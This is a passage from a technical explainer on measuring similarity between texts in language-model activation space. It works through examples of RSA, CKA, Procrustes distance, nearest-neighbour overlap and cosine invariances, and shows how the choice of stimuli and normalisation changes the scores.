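# Measuring similarity between texts in the activation space of language models, and how the choice of texts shapes the result

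## Texts as vectors, and how their distances are measured

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts text, usually the next word or piece of a word. It does this through arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and a researcher can copy out the list the model has computed for a given text partway through. The distance or angle between two such lists measures how far apart the two texts are inside the model. Researchers use these measurements to argue that a model groups texts by meaning, that two separately trained models organise language alike, or that a model organises language somewhat as people do.

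Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists developed most of this method before today's language models existed, to compare small neural networks and brain recordings. Much of its appeal is that it takes little compute and produces a single number, but that number is harder to interpret. Two systems can score as similar for reasons that have little to do with understanding the texts in the same way, and the score depends on which texts the researcher chose. Four short sentences are enough to show this dependence.

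### From a text to a vector

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token's starting vector is a row in a table of numbers that the model learned in training. This vector has 768 numbers in the base version of BERT, an early model from Google, and several thousand in large current models.

The vector then goes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does two things. An attention step mixes in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward step then works on each token separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

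$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention update} + \text{feed-forward update}.$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation vector is a reading of it at one layer.

A text of twenty tokens has twenty such vectors at every layer, and most analyses need one per text. One common choice is the last token's vector. In a model that reads from left to right, each token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last vector can reflect the whole text. But the model also uses this vector to predict what comes next, so it may reflect the likely continuation (or a final question mark) as much as the content. The other common choice is to average the vectors of all the tokens, which is called mean pooling. Averaging gives every part of the text some weight, but it includes early tokens whose vectors the model computed without access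 to the end of the sentence. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, average at the second-to-last layer and leave out the markers and filler that a model's software adds around a text.

The text that comes before the text of interest also affects its activation vector. Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox meets blackbox*, gave several models the same words from a Harry Potter chapter with different amounts of the preceding story. In BERT, adding context changed how the vectors were arranged, however much context was already there. So the stimulus, meaning the input whose activations an analyst records, is everything the model received, not just the sentence under study. All the stimuli in one analysis make up the stimulus set. Stacking their activation vectors as rows gives a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows,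 one per stimulus, and $p$ columns, one per coordinate.

### Distance between two texts

Three formulas do most of the work. Take two activation vectors $x$ and $y$ from the same layer of the same model. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}.$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, measured from the origin. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at a right angle:

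$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}.$$

Correlation distance subtracts from each vector the average of its own coordinates ($\bar x$ and $\bar y$), takes the cosine of what remains, and subtracts that from 1:

$$d_{\text{corr}}(x,y)=1-\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

These can disagree badly. Here are three vectors, each compared with (1, 2, 3):

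| Vector | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 6) | 3.74 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (11, 12, 13) | 17.32 | 0.95 | 0 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 2.83 | 0.71 | 2 |

The vector (3, 2, 1) is the nearest of the three by Euclidean distance, but by correlation distance it is as far away as any vector can be. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, and correlation distance also ignores any constant added to all its coordinates. Which formula is appropriate depends on whether length or a constant shift matters in the model being studied.

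Correlation distance is different from mean-centring, though the two are easy to confuse. Mean-centring subtracts the average vector of the whole stimulus set from every vector. This matters because activation vectors for unrelated texts tend to point in similar directions (anisotropy), which raises their cosine similarity before centring.

### Why two models need a different kind of comparison

A distance between two vectors in the same space is a first-order comparison. It works within one model but not between two. The models may have different widths, and Euclidean distance is undefined between a vector of 768 numbers and one of 4,096. Equal widths don't help much, because nothing in training ties coordinate 17 of one model to coordinate 17 of another. A network computes the same function if the units in a hidden layer are reordered and the weights on either side are reordered to match.

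Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they compare brain scans with a computer model, or one animal with another. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed a second-order comparison, which compares the distances between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. An analyst presents the same stimuli to both systems and, within each system, computes the distance between every pair of stimuli. These distances form a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a square table with a row and a column for each stimulus. A table of similarities, usually dot products or cosines, is a representational similarity matrix (RSM). The analyst can correlate the two systems' tables because they have the same size and labels, whatever the systems' units or voxels.

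The idea goes back to an argument among philosophers. Paul Churchland proposed in 1989 that a brain's state is a position in a space of neural activations, and that states close together in that space are close in meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied that this gives no way to compare two people, because their brains don't share a space and matching up the axes would require already knowing what each axis means. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the axes need not match, because two systems represent things alike if the distances among the points are alike. Churchland considered this answer decisive, but Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, disagreed. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* illustrates their objection with a dog. One person represents the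 dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people represent it differently. The paper argues that the objection also applies to today's method, and this seems right, because a table of distances shows which things a system separates but not which property it separates them by.

Laakso and Cottrell also ran experiments that share the strengths and weaknesses of the later work. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into five colour names. The networks received the samples in four different codes, which the researchers likened to the senses of different species. Three of the codes were versions of the measured light. The fourth was the sample's number in the list, which carried some information because the list was grouped by colour. For each network, they computed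 the Euclidean distances between samples at the hidden layer, then correlated those distances across networks. Networks with the same code but different random starting weights correlated above 0.87. Networks with different light-based codes correlated above 0.8, and pairs that included the list-number code correlated somewhat less.

A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Laakso and Cottrell excluded the networks with one or two hidden units, which failed to learn the task. The remaining networks still correlated at about 0.93 on average when they shared a code. For the light-based code, their hidden layers correlated with the inputs at only 0.23, so the hidden layers were not simply copying the input. But the correlation between the light-based code and the list-number code fell to about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training.

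These results are good evidence that networks can represent samples similarly despite different inputs and sizes. But every network had learned the same five labels. Any two networks that place the reds close together and far from the blues will share their largest distances, even if they arrange the shades of red differently. Samples in five well-separated groups therefore mostly test whether two systems form the same groups.

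### Representational similarity analysis, worked by hand

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the general form of this procedure. For systems $A$ and $B$ and texts $1,\dots,n$, compute the RDMs $D^A$ and $D^B$, list the $n(n-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal of each, and correlate the two lists:

$$\text{RSA}(A,B)=\rho\big(\text{vec}(D^A),\,\text{vec}(D^B)\big).$$

In one line, RSA compares the pattern of all pairwise distances in two systems. The name doesn't fix the ingredients. Laakso and Cottrell correlated Euclidean distances. Abnar and colleagues used cosine similarity inside each system and Pearson correlation, the ordinary kind, between systems. Wu and Khosla use correlation distance inside and Spearman correlation between. Spearman correlation replaces each distance by its rank, so only the order of the distances counts. For $m$ pairs with no ties it is

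$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_k g_k^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $g_k$ is the gap between the two ranks of pair $k$.

Take four texts:

- A: "The cat slept on the sofa."
- B: "The kitten slept on the sofa."
- C: "The cat slept on the roof."
- D: "Interest rates rose in March."

Four texts give six pairs. Suppose two models, P and Q, order the six distances like this, with 1 for the closest pair:

| Pair | Rank in P | Rank in Q | Gap squared |
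|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A–C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B–C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A–D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B–D | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| C–D | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared gaps add up to 4, so $\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 4}{6\times 35}=0.886$. That looks like strong agreement.

If we drop D, three pairs remain, A–B, A–C and B–C, with ranks 1, 2, 3 in P and 2, 1, 3 in Q. The squared gaps add up to 2, so $\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{3\times 8}=0.5$. The score is lower even though neither model has changed. Much of the earlier high score came from both models placing a sentence about interest rates far from three sentences about cats, which almost any pair of models would do. That score hid the fact that P and Q disagree about whether a kitten on the sofa or a cat on the roof is closer to a cat on the sofa.

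Removing a sentence can also raise the score. If we drop B instead of D, the remaining pairs are A–C, A–D and C–D. Both models put these in the same order, so the score is exactly 1. Dropping C also gives 1, and dropping A gives 0.5. The same two models therefore score 0.5, 0.886 or 1, depending on which sentences are in the set.

Four texts are too few for a reliable score. With only three pairs, two random rankings score 0.5 or more half the time, so a score needs a null baseline, the value that unrelated systems would get. Larger sets make the score more stable, but a thousand sentences drawn from the web will still differ mostly in topic. Wu and Khosla note that broadly sampled sentences mostly contrast topics and concepts, while controlled sets can isolate finer differences of meaning or grammar.

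Every text takes part in $n-1$ distances, so the entries of an RDM are not independent observations. With four texts, removing one removes three of the six distances. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, therefore treat the stimuli as a random sample from a larger population. They draw new sets from the original stimuli with replacement, recompute the score for each set, skipping entries that pair a stimulus with its own copy, and use the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. This spread estimates how much the score would vary with new stimuli of the same sort, but not how it would change with stimuli of a different sort.

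### CKA, Procrustes distance and nearest neighbours

Machine-learning researchers more often use centered kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Take the matrices $X$ and $Y$ of the two systems, with the same texts in the same order, and subtract from each column its average. Then $XX^\top$ is a table of dot products between every pair of texts in the first system, and $YY^\top$ is the same table for the second. Linear CKA compares those two tables: it is the cosine of the angle between them, with each table treated as one long vector. The formula simplifies to

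$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The simplification rests on a neat identity. Multiplying the two text-by-text tables entry by entry and adding up gives the same total as squaring and adding the dot products between every column of $X$ and every column of $Y$. The score runs from 0 to 1.

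If each system has just one coordinate, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns. Suppose the first system puts sentences A to D at 0, 1, 2 and 9, and the second puts them at 1, 2, 0 and 9. CKA is 0.88 with D and 0.25 without it. The outlying sentence affects the result even more here than in the ranked example, because CKA uses the sizes of dot products, not their order.

CKA does not change if an analyst rotates either space or stretches it equally in all directions. It does change under uneven stretching, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. Some older measures, such as canonical correlation analysis, are unaffected by any invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every measure of that kind gives the same score to any two representations whose vectors for the $n$ texts are linearly independent, which requires at least $n$ coordinates. Language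 models usually meet this condition. With 150 sentences and models that use 4,096 coordinates, such a measure would typically give every pair of models the same score, however similar or different they are.

RSA and CKA have separate literatures, but they are formally equivalent once RSA includes a mean-centring step, as the neuroscientist Alex Williams points out in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*. The squared Euclidean distance between two texts equals the sum of each text's dot product with itself, minus twice the dot product between them. Once the data are centred, a table of squared distances therefore determines the table of dot products, and vice versa. Turning distances into ranks, as in the cat example, breaks the equivalence.

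Procrustes distance works on the points directly. Rotate and reflect one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measure what is left over:

$$d_{\text{Proc}}(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F.$$

This distance therefore compares the overall shapes of two clouds after the best rotation. *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* first subtracts the mean of each column and then divides each matrix by its overall size $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, so that position and scale don't affect the result. The squared distance then ranges from 0 to 2. In the one-coordinate example, it is 0.12 with all four sentences and 1.00 without D. Wu and Khosla use a variant that finds the rotation on intact texts, keeps it fixed, and scores how well it fits evaluation texts. A single rotation $Q$ requires both systems to have the same width, so if their widths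 differ, an analyst has to pad or compress one of them.

The last measure looks only at each text's closest neighbours. For text $i$, let $N_k^A(i)$ be its $k$ nearest texts in system $A$. Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) is the average share that the two systems have in common:

$$\text{mKNN}(A,B)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

In the cat example with $k=1$, models P and Q agree that A is the nearest neighbour of B, C and D but disagree about A's nearest neighbour, so mKNN is 0.75. Texts beyond the $k$ nearest don't affect the score, so it would stay the same if the interest-rate sentence were ten times further away. Chance agreement is $k/(n-1)$, here one in three, so for a fixed $k$ the same score is further above chance in a large set than in a small one.

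Two systems can agree on the local arrangement of points but not the global one, or the reverse. Wu and Khosla simulated 20 points in five clusters. In one version, both systems had identical arrangements inside each cluster but placed the clusters differently. RSA over all pairs was 0.14, while a version of RSA restricted to near neighbours gave 1.00. In another version, the systems agreed on where the clusters lay, but the points inside each cluster were scrambled. Overall RSA was then 0.93 and the near-neighbour score was −0.16. In either version, an analyst could describe the two systems as nearly identical or as unrelated by reporting only one of the scores.

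### What the analyst has to choose

Any similarity score therefore depends on five choices: the texts, the layer, the token or average, the measure, and the preprocessing. There is no standard setting for them. For the layer, *ReSi* (2025), a benchmark for similarity measures, uses the final hidden layer by default, Wu and Khosla use the one before it, and Abnar and colleagues use the first and the last. When Abnar and colleagues compared BERT's first layer with its last on the same words, the RSA score was only about 0.35, so two analysts who chose different layers could find the same texts arranged quite differently in the same model.

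The number of similarity measures has also grown. Williams cites a review that found well over 30 in use, and he advises reporting several because each picks up something different. This is sensible, but it helps less with the choice of texts, since all the reported measures use the same stimulus set. Each of Wu and Khosla's experiments has its own stimuli and baseline, and they warn that absolute RSA values may not be comparable across experiments, even within their own paper.

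## What the mathematics says a similarity score cannot detect

Similarity measures disagree partly because each one ignores different changes to the vectors. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation doesn't change the score. Some invariance is necessary, since a measure that depended on the order of a network's units would be useless for comparing networks. But a measure can also ignore a change to something the model uses, or respond to a change that leaves the model's computation exactly as it was. Several of these mismatches can be proved with algebra, without an experiment.

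### What each measure ignores

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measures by the largest family of transformations that leave each measure's score unchanged. With shifts treated separately, the measures defined so far behave as follows. For a measure that compares two systems, the transformation is applied to only one of them.

| Measure | Rotation | Equal scaling of all axes | Adding one vector to every point | Stretching one axis |
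|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | same | changes | same | changes |
| Cosine similarity | same | same | changes | changes |
| Correlation distance | changes | same | changes | changes |
| RSA on Euclidean distances | same | same | same | changes |
| Linear CKA | same | same | same | changes |
| Procrustes distance, centred and normalised | same | same | same | changes |
| mKNN on Euclidean distances | same | same | same | changes |
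| Canonical correlation analysis | same | same | same | same |

Unlike the other measures, correlation distance can change when the vectors are rotated or reflected, because the average it subtracts from each vector depends on the choice of axes. The earlier pair, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), has a correlation distance of 2. If we flip the sign of the middle coordinate in both, the vectors become (1, −2, 3) and (3, −2, 1), and the correlation distance falls to 0.32, while their cosine similarity stays at 0.71. When the coordinate averages are small compared with the lengths of the vectors, correlation distance nearly equals cosine distance, and the choice of axes has little effect.

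### Position relative to the origin

Euclidean distances between points don't depend on where the whole set of points lies. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart and have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which are still 1.41 apart but have a cosine similarity of 0.995. RSA on Euclidean distances gives the same result for both pairs, but a network might process them differently. For example, a unit that activates only when its inputs add up to more than 5 would be inactive for the first pair and active for the second.

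Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Framed RSA*, restore the missing information by adding two artificial patterns to the real stimuli: the origin, and a pattern $c$ with the same value in every coordinate. For an activation vector $x$, the two new squared distances are

$$d(x,0)^2=\lVert x\rVert^2,\qquad d(x,c)^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert c\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot c.$$

The squared distance from a stimulus's activation vector $x$ to the origin is the squared length of $x$. Subtracting this from the squared distance between $x$ and $c$ leaves a constant minus $2\,x\cdot c$. Because the coordinates of $c$ are all equal, $x\cdot c$ is proportional to the sum of the coordinates of $x$. The enlarged RDM, which includes both distances, therefore gives each stimulus's average activation as well as its distances to the other stimuli.

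Taylor and Kriegeskorte tested framed RSA on brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. They tried to match the RDM of each of 14 visual regions in one person to the same region's RDM averaged over the other seven people. Framed RSA identified the right region more often than ordinary RSA, and each of the two added patterns helped. Using only the average response to each stimulus worked worse than framed RSA with few stimuli but better with many. In a second test, on ten copies of the image-recognition network AlexNet trained from different random starts, framed RSA was better than both alternatives at identifying which layer an RDM came from.

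The information that ordinary RSA discards can identify a brain region or a layer. For a language model, the origin is a safer reference than the constant pattern, because rotating the activation space never changes an activation's distance from the origin but can change its distance from the constant pattern.

### Rescaling that changes cosines but no prediction

Cosine similarity reacts to position, but it has a different weakness. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, demonstrate it for matrix factorisation, a method that recommender systems use. The data are a matrix $X$ with a row for each user and a column for each item, recording which items each user chose. The model learns two matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that

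$$X\approx XAB^\top.$$

Each row of $XA$ is a user's vector, and each row of $B$ is an item's vector. A user's predicted interest in an item is the dot product of their vectors.

Now choose any diagonal matrix $D$ with no zeros on its diagonal. Multiplying by $D$ stretches or shrinks each axis by its own factor. Replace $A$ with $AD$ and $B$ with $BD^{-1}$. The factors cancel:

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = A\,D\,D^{-1}B^\top = AB^\top.$$

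Every prediction is exactly what it was, but the item vectors have changed shape, and the angles between them have changed too.

Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user has the vector (2, 1). The predicted scores are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Stretch the first axis of the item vectors by 3 and shrink the first axis of the user vector by 3. The items are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), the user is (2/3, 1), and the scores are still 3 and 1. But the cosine between the items is

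$$\frac{3\times3-1\times1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}}=0.8.$$

Shrinking the items' first axis by a factor of 3 instead gives a cosine of −0.8. In general, stretching it by a factor of $s$ gives $(s^2-1)/(s^2+1)$, so the cosine can take any value strictly between −1 and 1 while the recommendations stay fixed. The cosine therefore has little meaning as a measure of how similar these two items are in the model.

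Whether training leaves this freedom open depends on the penalty that it places on large numbers. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives:

$$\lVert X-XAB^\top\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert AB^\top\rVert_F^2$$

and

$$\lVert X-XAB^\top\rVert_F^2+\lambda\big(\lVert XA\rVert_F^2+\lVert B\rVert_F^2\big).$$

The first objective depends only on the product $AB^\top$, so $D$ cancels and every rescaled solution is equally good. If the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one permitted choice of $D$ gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. This objective is a realistic choice, since earlier work that Steck and colleagues cite found that it predicts unseen data better than the second. The second objective penalises the two sets of vectors separately, so stretching one set and shrinking the other changes the penalty. Its solution is unique up to rotation, and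 rotation doesn't change cosines, so its cosines are unique. Uniqueness doesn't guarantee that they measure meaning well, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether they do.

They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, and trained models with 50-dimensional vectors. For the same model trained with the first objective, three reasonable choices of $D$ produced very different cosine similarities between items.

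Bouhsine (*In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, 2026) accepts the algebra but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. He argues that the problem is computing cosines on vectors whose training never constrained their angles. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, a rescaled solution will usually break that requirement, so the optimiser can't reach it. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) is also half the squared Euclidean distance, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order. Image–text models such as CLIP and many sentence-embedding models normalise their vectors to length 1 during training.

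The proof needs one more condition. The unit-length constraint removes the freedom to rescale coordinates only if the lists of the vectors' squared coordinates span the whole space, which takes at least as many vectors as coordinates. The vectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which have length 1 and cosine 0, fail this condition. Multiplying their first coordinates by $3/\sqrt5$ and their second by $1/\sqrt5$ gives $(3,1)/\sqrt{10}$ and $(3,-1)/\sqrt{10}$, which also have length 1 but have cosine 0.8. A large catalogue of items normally meets the condition, so Bouhsine's conclusion holds for the embedding models he has in mind.

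### Whether this reaches a language model's hidden states

The reply doesn't cover raw hidden states, because a language model's usual training objective rewards good predictions of the next token and doesn't hold the hidden vectors to length 1. Normalising them afterwards doesn't help, as Bouhsine concedes, because the stretching has already altered their directions. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, but they prove nothing about them. Whether hidden states have the problem is still an open question, and the answer depends on where in the model an analyst reads the vectors.

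This freedom exists at the output layer. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from the dot product of a vector for the text so far, $\lambda(x)$, and a vector for the candidate token, $\gamma(y)$. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) replace $\gamma(y)$ with $M\gamma(y)+\beta$ and $\lambda(x)$ with $M^{-\top}\lambda(x)$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix and $\beta$ any fixed vector. The matrices cancel as before, and $\beta$ adds the same amount to every candidate token's score, so it drops out when the model turns scores into probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) restates a known converse result that, if the data are diverse enough, two models of this kind with the same probabilities have text vectors that differ only by an invertible linear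 map.

Park and colleagues conclude that training does not determine a particular way to measure angles in activation space. They propose replacing the ordinary dot product with one that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, such as English versus French and male versus female. They estimate this new product from the spread of the token vectors. The right-angle requirement still leaves one free number per coordinate, and they choose the simplest option for these.

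The residual stream is more constrained because many current models read it through RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root-mean-square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Stretching the first axis of the stream by a factor of 3 makes the vector (1, 1) 2.24 times as long, but (1, 3) only 1.34 times as long. RMSNorm's divisor grows by a different factor for each vector, so no fixed change to the neighbouring weights can undo the stretch for both.

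*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) works out which rotations and reflections the stream allows. If the gains stay where they are and differ from one coordinate to another, only reorderings of the coordinates and sign flips are allowed. If the gains are first merged into the neighbouring weights, any rotation is allowed. None of these transformations changes a cosine. In Sweeney's tests on seven pretrained networks, allowed transformations moved the output scores by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error. Flipping signs at random in GPT-2, which uses a different normalisation step and doesn't allow sign flips, moved them by about 106.

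The rescaling that Steck and colleagues found doesn't apply to raw hidden states in models with RMSNorm, but it does apply to the output of the last RMSNorm. Tripling a coordinate's gain in that RMSNorm and dividing the matching output weights by 3 changes no prediction, provided that the model doesn't reuse those weights for its input tokens. It does change cosines computed after the RMSNorm, though not those computed before it. A study that uses "the final hidden layer" therefore has to specify whether it means before or after the last RMSNorm.

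The normalisation step also affects the choice of formula. Sign flips changed the correlation distance in the earlier example from 2 to 0.32. An RMSNorm model allows such flips, so cosine similarity is safer for it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates. Adding a large constant to every coordinate in the stream therefore changes no prediction, but it pushes every cosine towards 1. Correlation distance is safer for such a model because it ignores the constant.

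In the attention step, each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how strongly the first token draws on the second. Yao and colleagues point out that transforming all of a model's queries by an invertible matrix, and its keys by the matching inverse, changes the cosines between keys without changing the residual stream or any output. This affects at least one practical method, KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two versions of a model that compute the same function could therefore discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but they argue that these cosines can't explain why.

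One reasonable objection is that training produces one set of weights, and their geometry is a fact about the model people use, even if other weights would have worked equally well. Yao and colleagues grant this, but add that a geometry other equivalent weights would not share belongs to one training run, and that researchers who want to claim more should show that it recurs across runs. That seems fair. Sweeney's theorem covers only ways of rewriting one model's weights, so two separately trained models could make the same predictions even if no rotation relates their hidden states. Even a well-defined cosine may be a poor guide to meaning.

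### Four neurons on a ring

Every change so far has been a linear map applied to a model's internal vectors. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a change that starts with the stimuli. The paper's simplest case can be computed by hand.

The stimuli are the points of a circle, each given by an angle $\psi$. Four artificial neurons have preferred angles spaced a quarter-turn apart, at $\varphi$, $\varphi+90°$, $\varphi+180°$ and $\varphi+270°$. A neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred angle $\theta_i$, or zero if that cosine is negative:

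$$h_i(\psi)=\max\big(0,\cos(\psi-\theta_i)\big).$$

The offset $\varphi$ rotates all four preferred angles by the same amount. Its value is arbitrary, like the choice of which seat at a round table to number first.

The offset does not change how much information the neurons carry about the stimulus. At most two neurons are active at once, and their preferred directions are perpendicular. Multiplying each neuron's activation by a unit vector in its preferred direction and adding the results therefore gives exactly the original point on the circle. This readout works for every stimulus and every $\varphi$, as long as it rotates with the neurons.

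The similarities between stimuli do change. Here are the activation vectors for the stimuli at 0° and 90°:

| Offset $\varphi$ | Activations at 0° | Activations at 90° | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 15° | (0.97, 0, 0, 0.26) | (0.26, 0.97, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 0.50 |

In general the vectors are $(\cos\varphi,0,0,\sin\varphi)$ and $(\sin\varphi,\cos\varphi,0,0)$, with dot product $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. Each vector has length 1, so this is also their cosine similarity. For the four stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the whole RSM for an offset from 0° up to 90° is

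$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho&0&\rho\\ \rho&1&\rho&0\\ 0&\rho&1&\rho\\ \rho&0&\rho&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho=\sin\varphi\cos\varphi.$$

At an offset of 0°, the four stimuli have zero similarity to one another, while at 45° neighbouring stimuli have a similarity of one half. CKA between the two versions is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82, although the same information can be read from both.

RSA gives a different answer on the same four stimuli. At any offset strictly between 0° and 90°, the four pairs of neighbours are all separated by one distance and the two opposite pairs by a larger one. Any two such offsets therefore have an RSA score of exactly 1, so RSA misses the change between them entirely. At 0°, all six distances are equal, and RSA gives no score because a correlation with a list of identical numbers is undefined.

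### When two similarity matrices must agree

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general rule behind this example. Let $h(x)$ be the activation vector for stimulus $x$ before a change and $\tilde h(x)$ the vector after it. The two versions have the same dot product for every possible pair of stimuli if and only if there is an orthogonal matrix $O$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) such that

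$$\tilde h(x)=O\,h(x)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

One direction is easy, because rotations preserve dot products. For the other, pick a few stimuli whose activation vectors span the space that the first version uses. Their dot products match in the two versions, so some rotation carries one group of vectors onto the other. For any further stimulus, the squared gap between $\tilde h(x)$ and $O\,h(x)$ is

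$$\lVert\tilde h(x)\rVert^2-2\,\tilde h(x)\cdot O\,h(x)+\lVert h(x)\rVert^2.$$

Because all the dot products match, $\tilde h(x)\cdot O\,h(x)$ equals $\lVert h(x)\rVert^2$, and so does $\lVert\tilde h(x)\rVert^2$. The gap is therefore zero.

Anyone who could show that two complete matrices are equal would know that a rotated readout can extract from one system anything a linear readout extracts from the other. The ring fails the condition because turning the circle of stimuli doesn't rotate the activation vectors. Two vectors that are at a right angle at offset 0° are 60° apart at offset 45°, and a rotation can't change the angle between vectors.

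The claim that the offset makes no difference to function holds only for tasks that respect the symmetry. All angles must be equally common, turning a stimulus must turn the right answer with it, and the penalty for an error must depend only on how far off the answer is. If upright stimuli matter more than tilted ones, for example, the offset can affect performance. For tasks that meet these conditions, the claim still holds when ordinary kinds of noise are added to the neurons.

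Exact symmetries are rare in language. The days of the week come closest, and Yao and colleagues cite work that found circular arrangements of days and months inside language models. But any task that treats Saturday differently from Tuesday breaks the symmetry. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth worked with circles, spheres and images, so their result shows what can go wrong in principle, but not how often it does in a language model.

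The effect also shrinks quickly as neurons are added. With $n$ neurons of the same width, where $n$ is a multiple of four, the cosine between stimuli a quarter-turn apart varies over a range of $\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$, which is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. Larger networks can still show the effect, however. It returns if each neuron responds to a narrower range of angles, and some of the paper's trained networks with 15 neurons ended up using only four distinct directions.

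The sensitivity is sometimes useful. At offset 0° each of the four test stimuli has its own neuron, while at 45° every neuron responds to two of them. A researcher studying how neurons specialise would want a measure that distinguishes these cases.

### Two inferences that fail

According to the paper, a finite set of test stimuli can hide the effect or exaggerate it. Two versions of the ring, with offsets of 30° and 80°, are enough to show both.

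In a first test with stimuli at 0°, 10° and 20°, the same two neurons in each version respond to all three stimuli, and the dot product of any pair of responses is the cosine of the angle between the stimuli. The two RSMs are identical, with entries of 0.98 for stimuli 10° apart and 0.94 for stimuli 20° apart. An analyst with only these three stimuli might wrongly conclude that the two networks use the same code up to a rotation. Equal matrices on a finite set do not establish this, because the theorem requires equality for every pair of stimuli, including untested ones.

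If we add a stimulus at 60°, its similarity to the stimulus at 0° is 0.75 in the first version and 0.50 in the second. The networks do the same thing with their inputs on any task that respects the symmetry, even though their similarity matrices differ. Different matrices therefore do not show that networks function differently, because function can survive changes other than rotations.

A wider stimulus set helps with the first mistake because it gives a difference more chances to appear. In the ring, one stimulus outside the original narrow range was enough to reveal the difference. A wider set doesn't help with the second mistake, because these two networks' matrices remain unequal however many stimuli the analyst adds. The analyst has to look at the task or the networks' outputs to find out whether the difference matters.

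## Why unrelated texts look alike in activation space

Adding 10 to every coordinate of (1, 0) and (0, 1) raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.995. Training similarly shifts a language model's activation vectors, which usually lie far from the origin in a shared direction. This offset is the usual source of anisotropy, and it means that even unrelated texts can have a raw cosine of 0.9.

A short calculation shows how large the offset has to be. Let $m$ be the average activation vector of a large stimulus set, and let $s$ be the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the vectors from $m$. For two texts picked at random, the deviations from $m$ cancel on average, so the expected dot product is $\lVert m\rVert^2$. The average squared length is $\lVert m\rVert^2+s^2$. If the lengths don't vary much, a random pair therefore has

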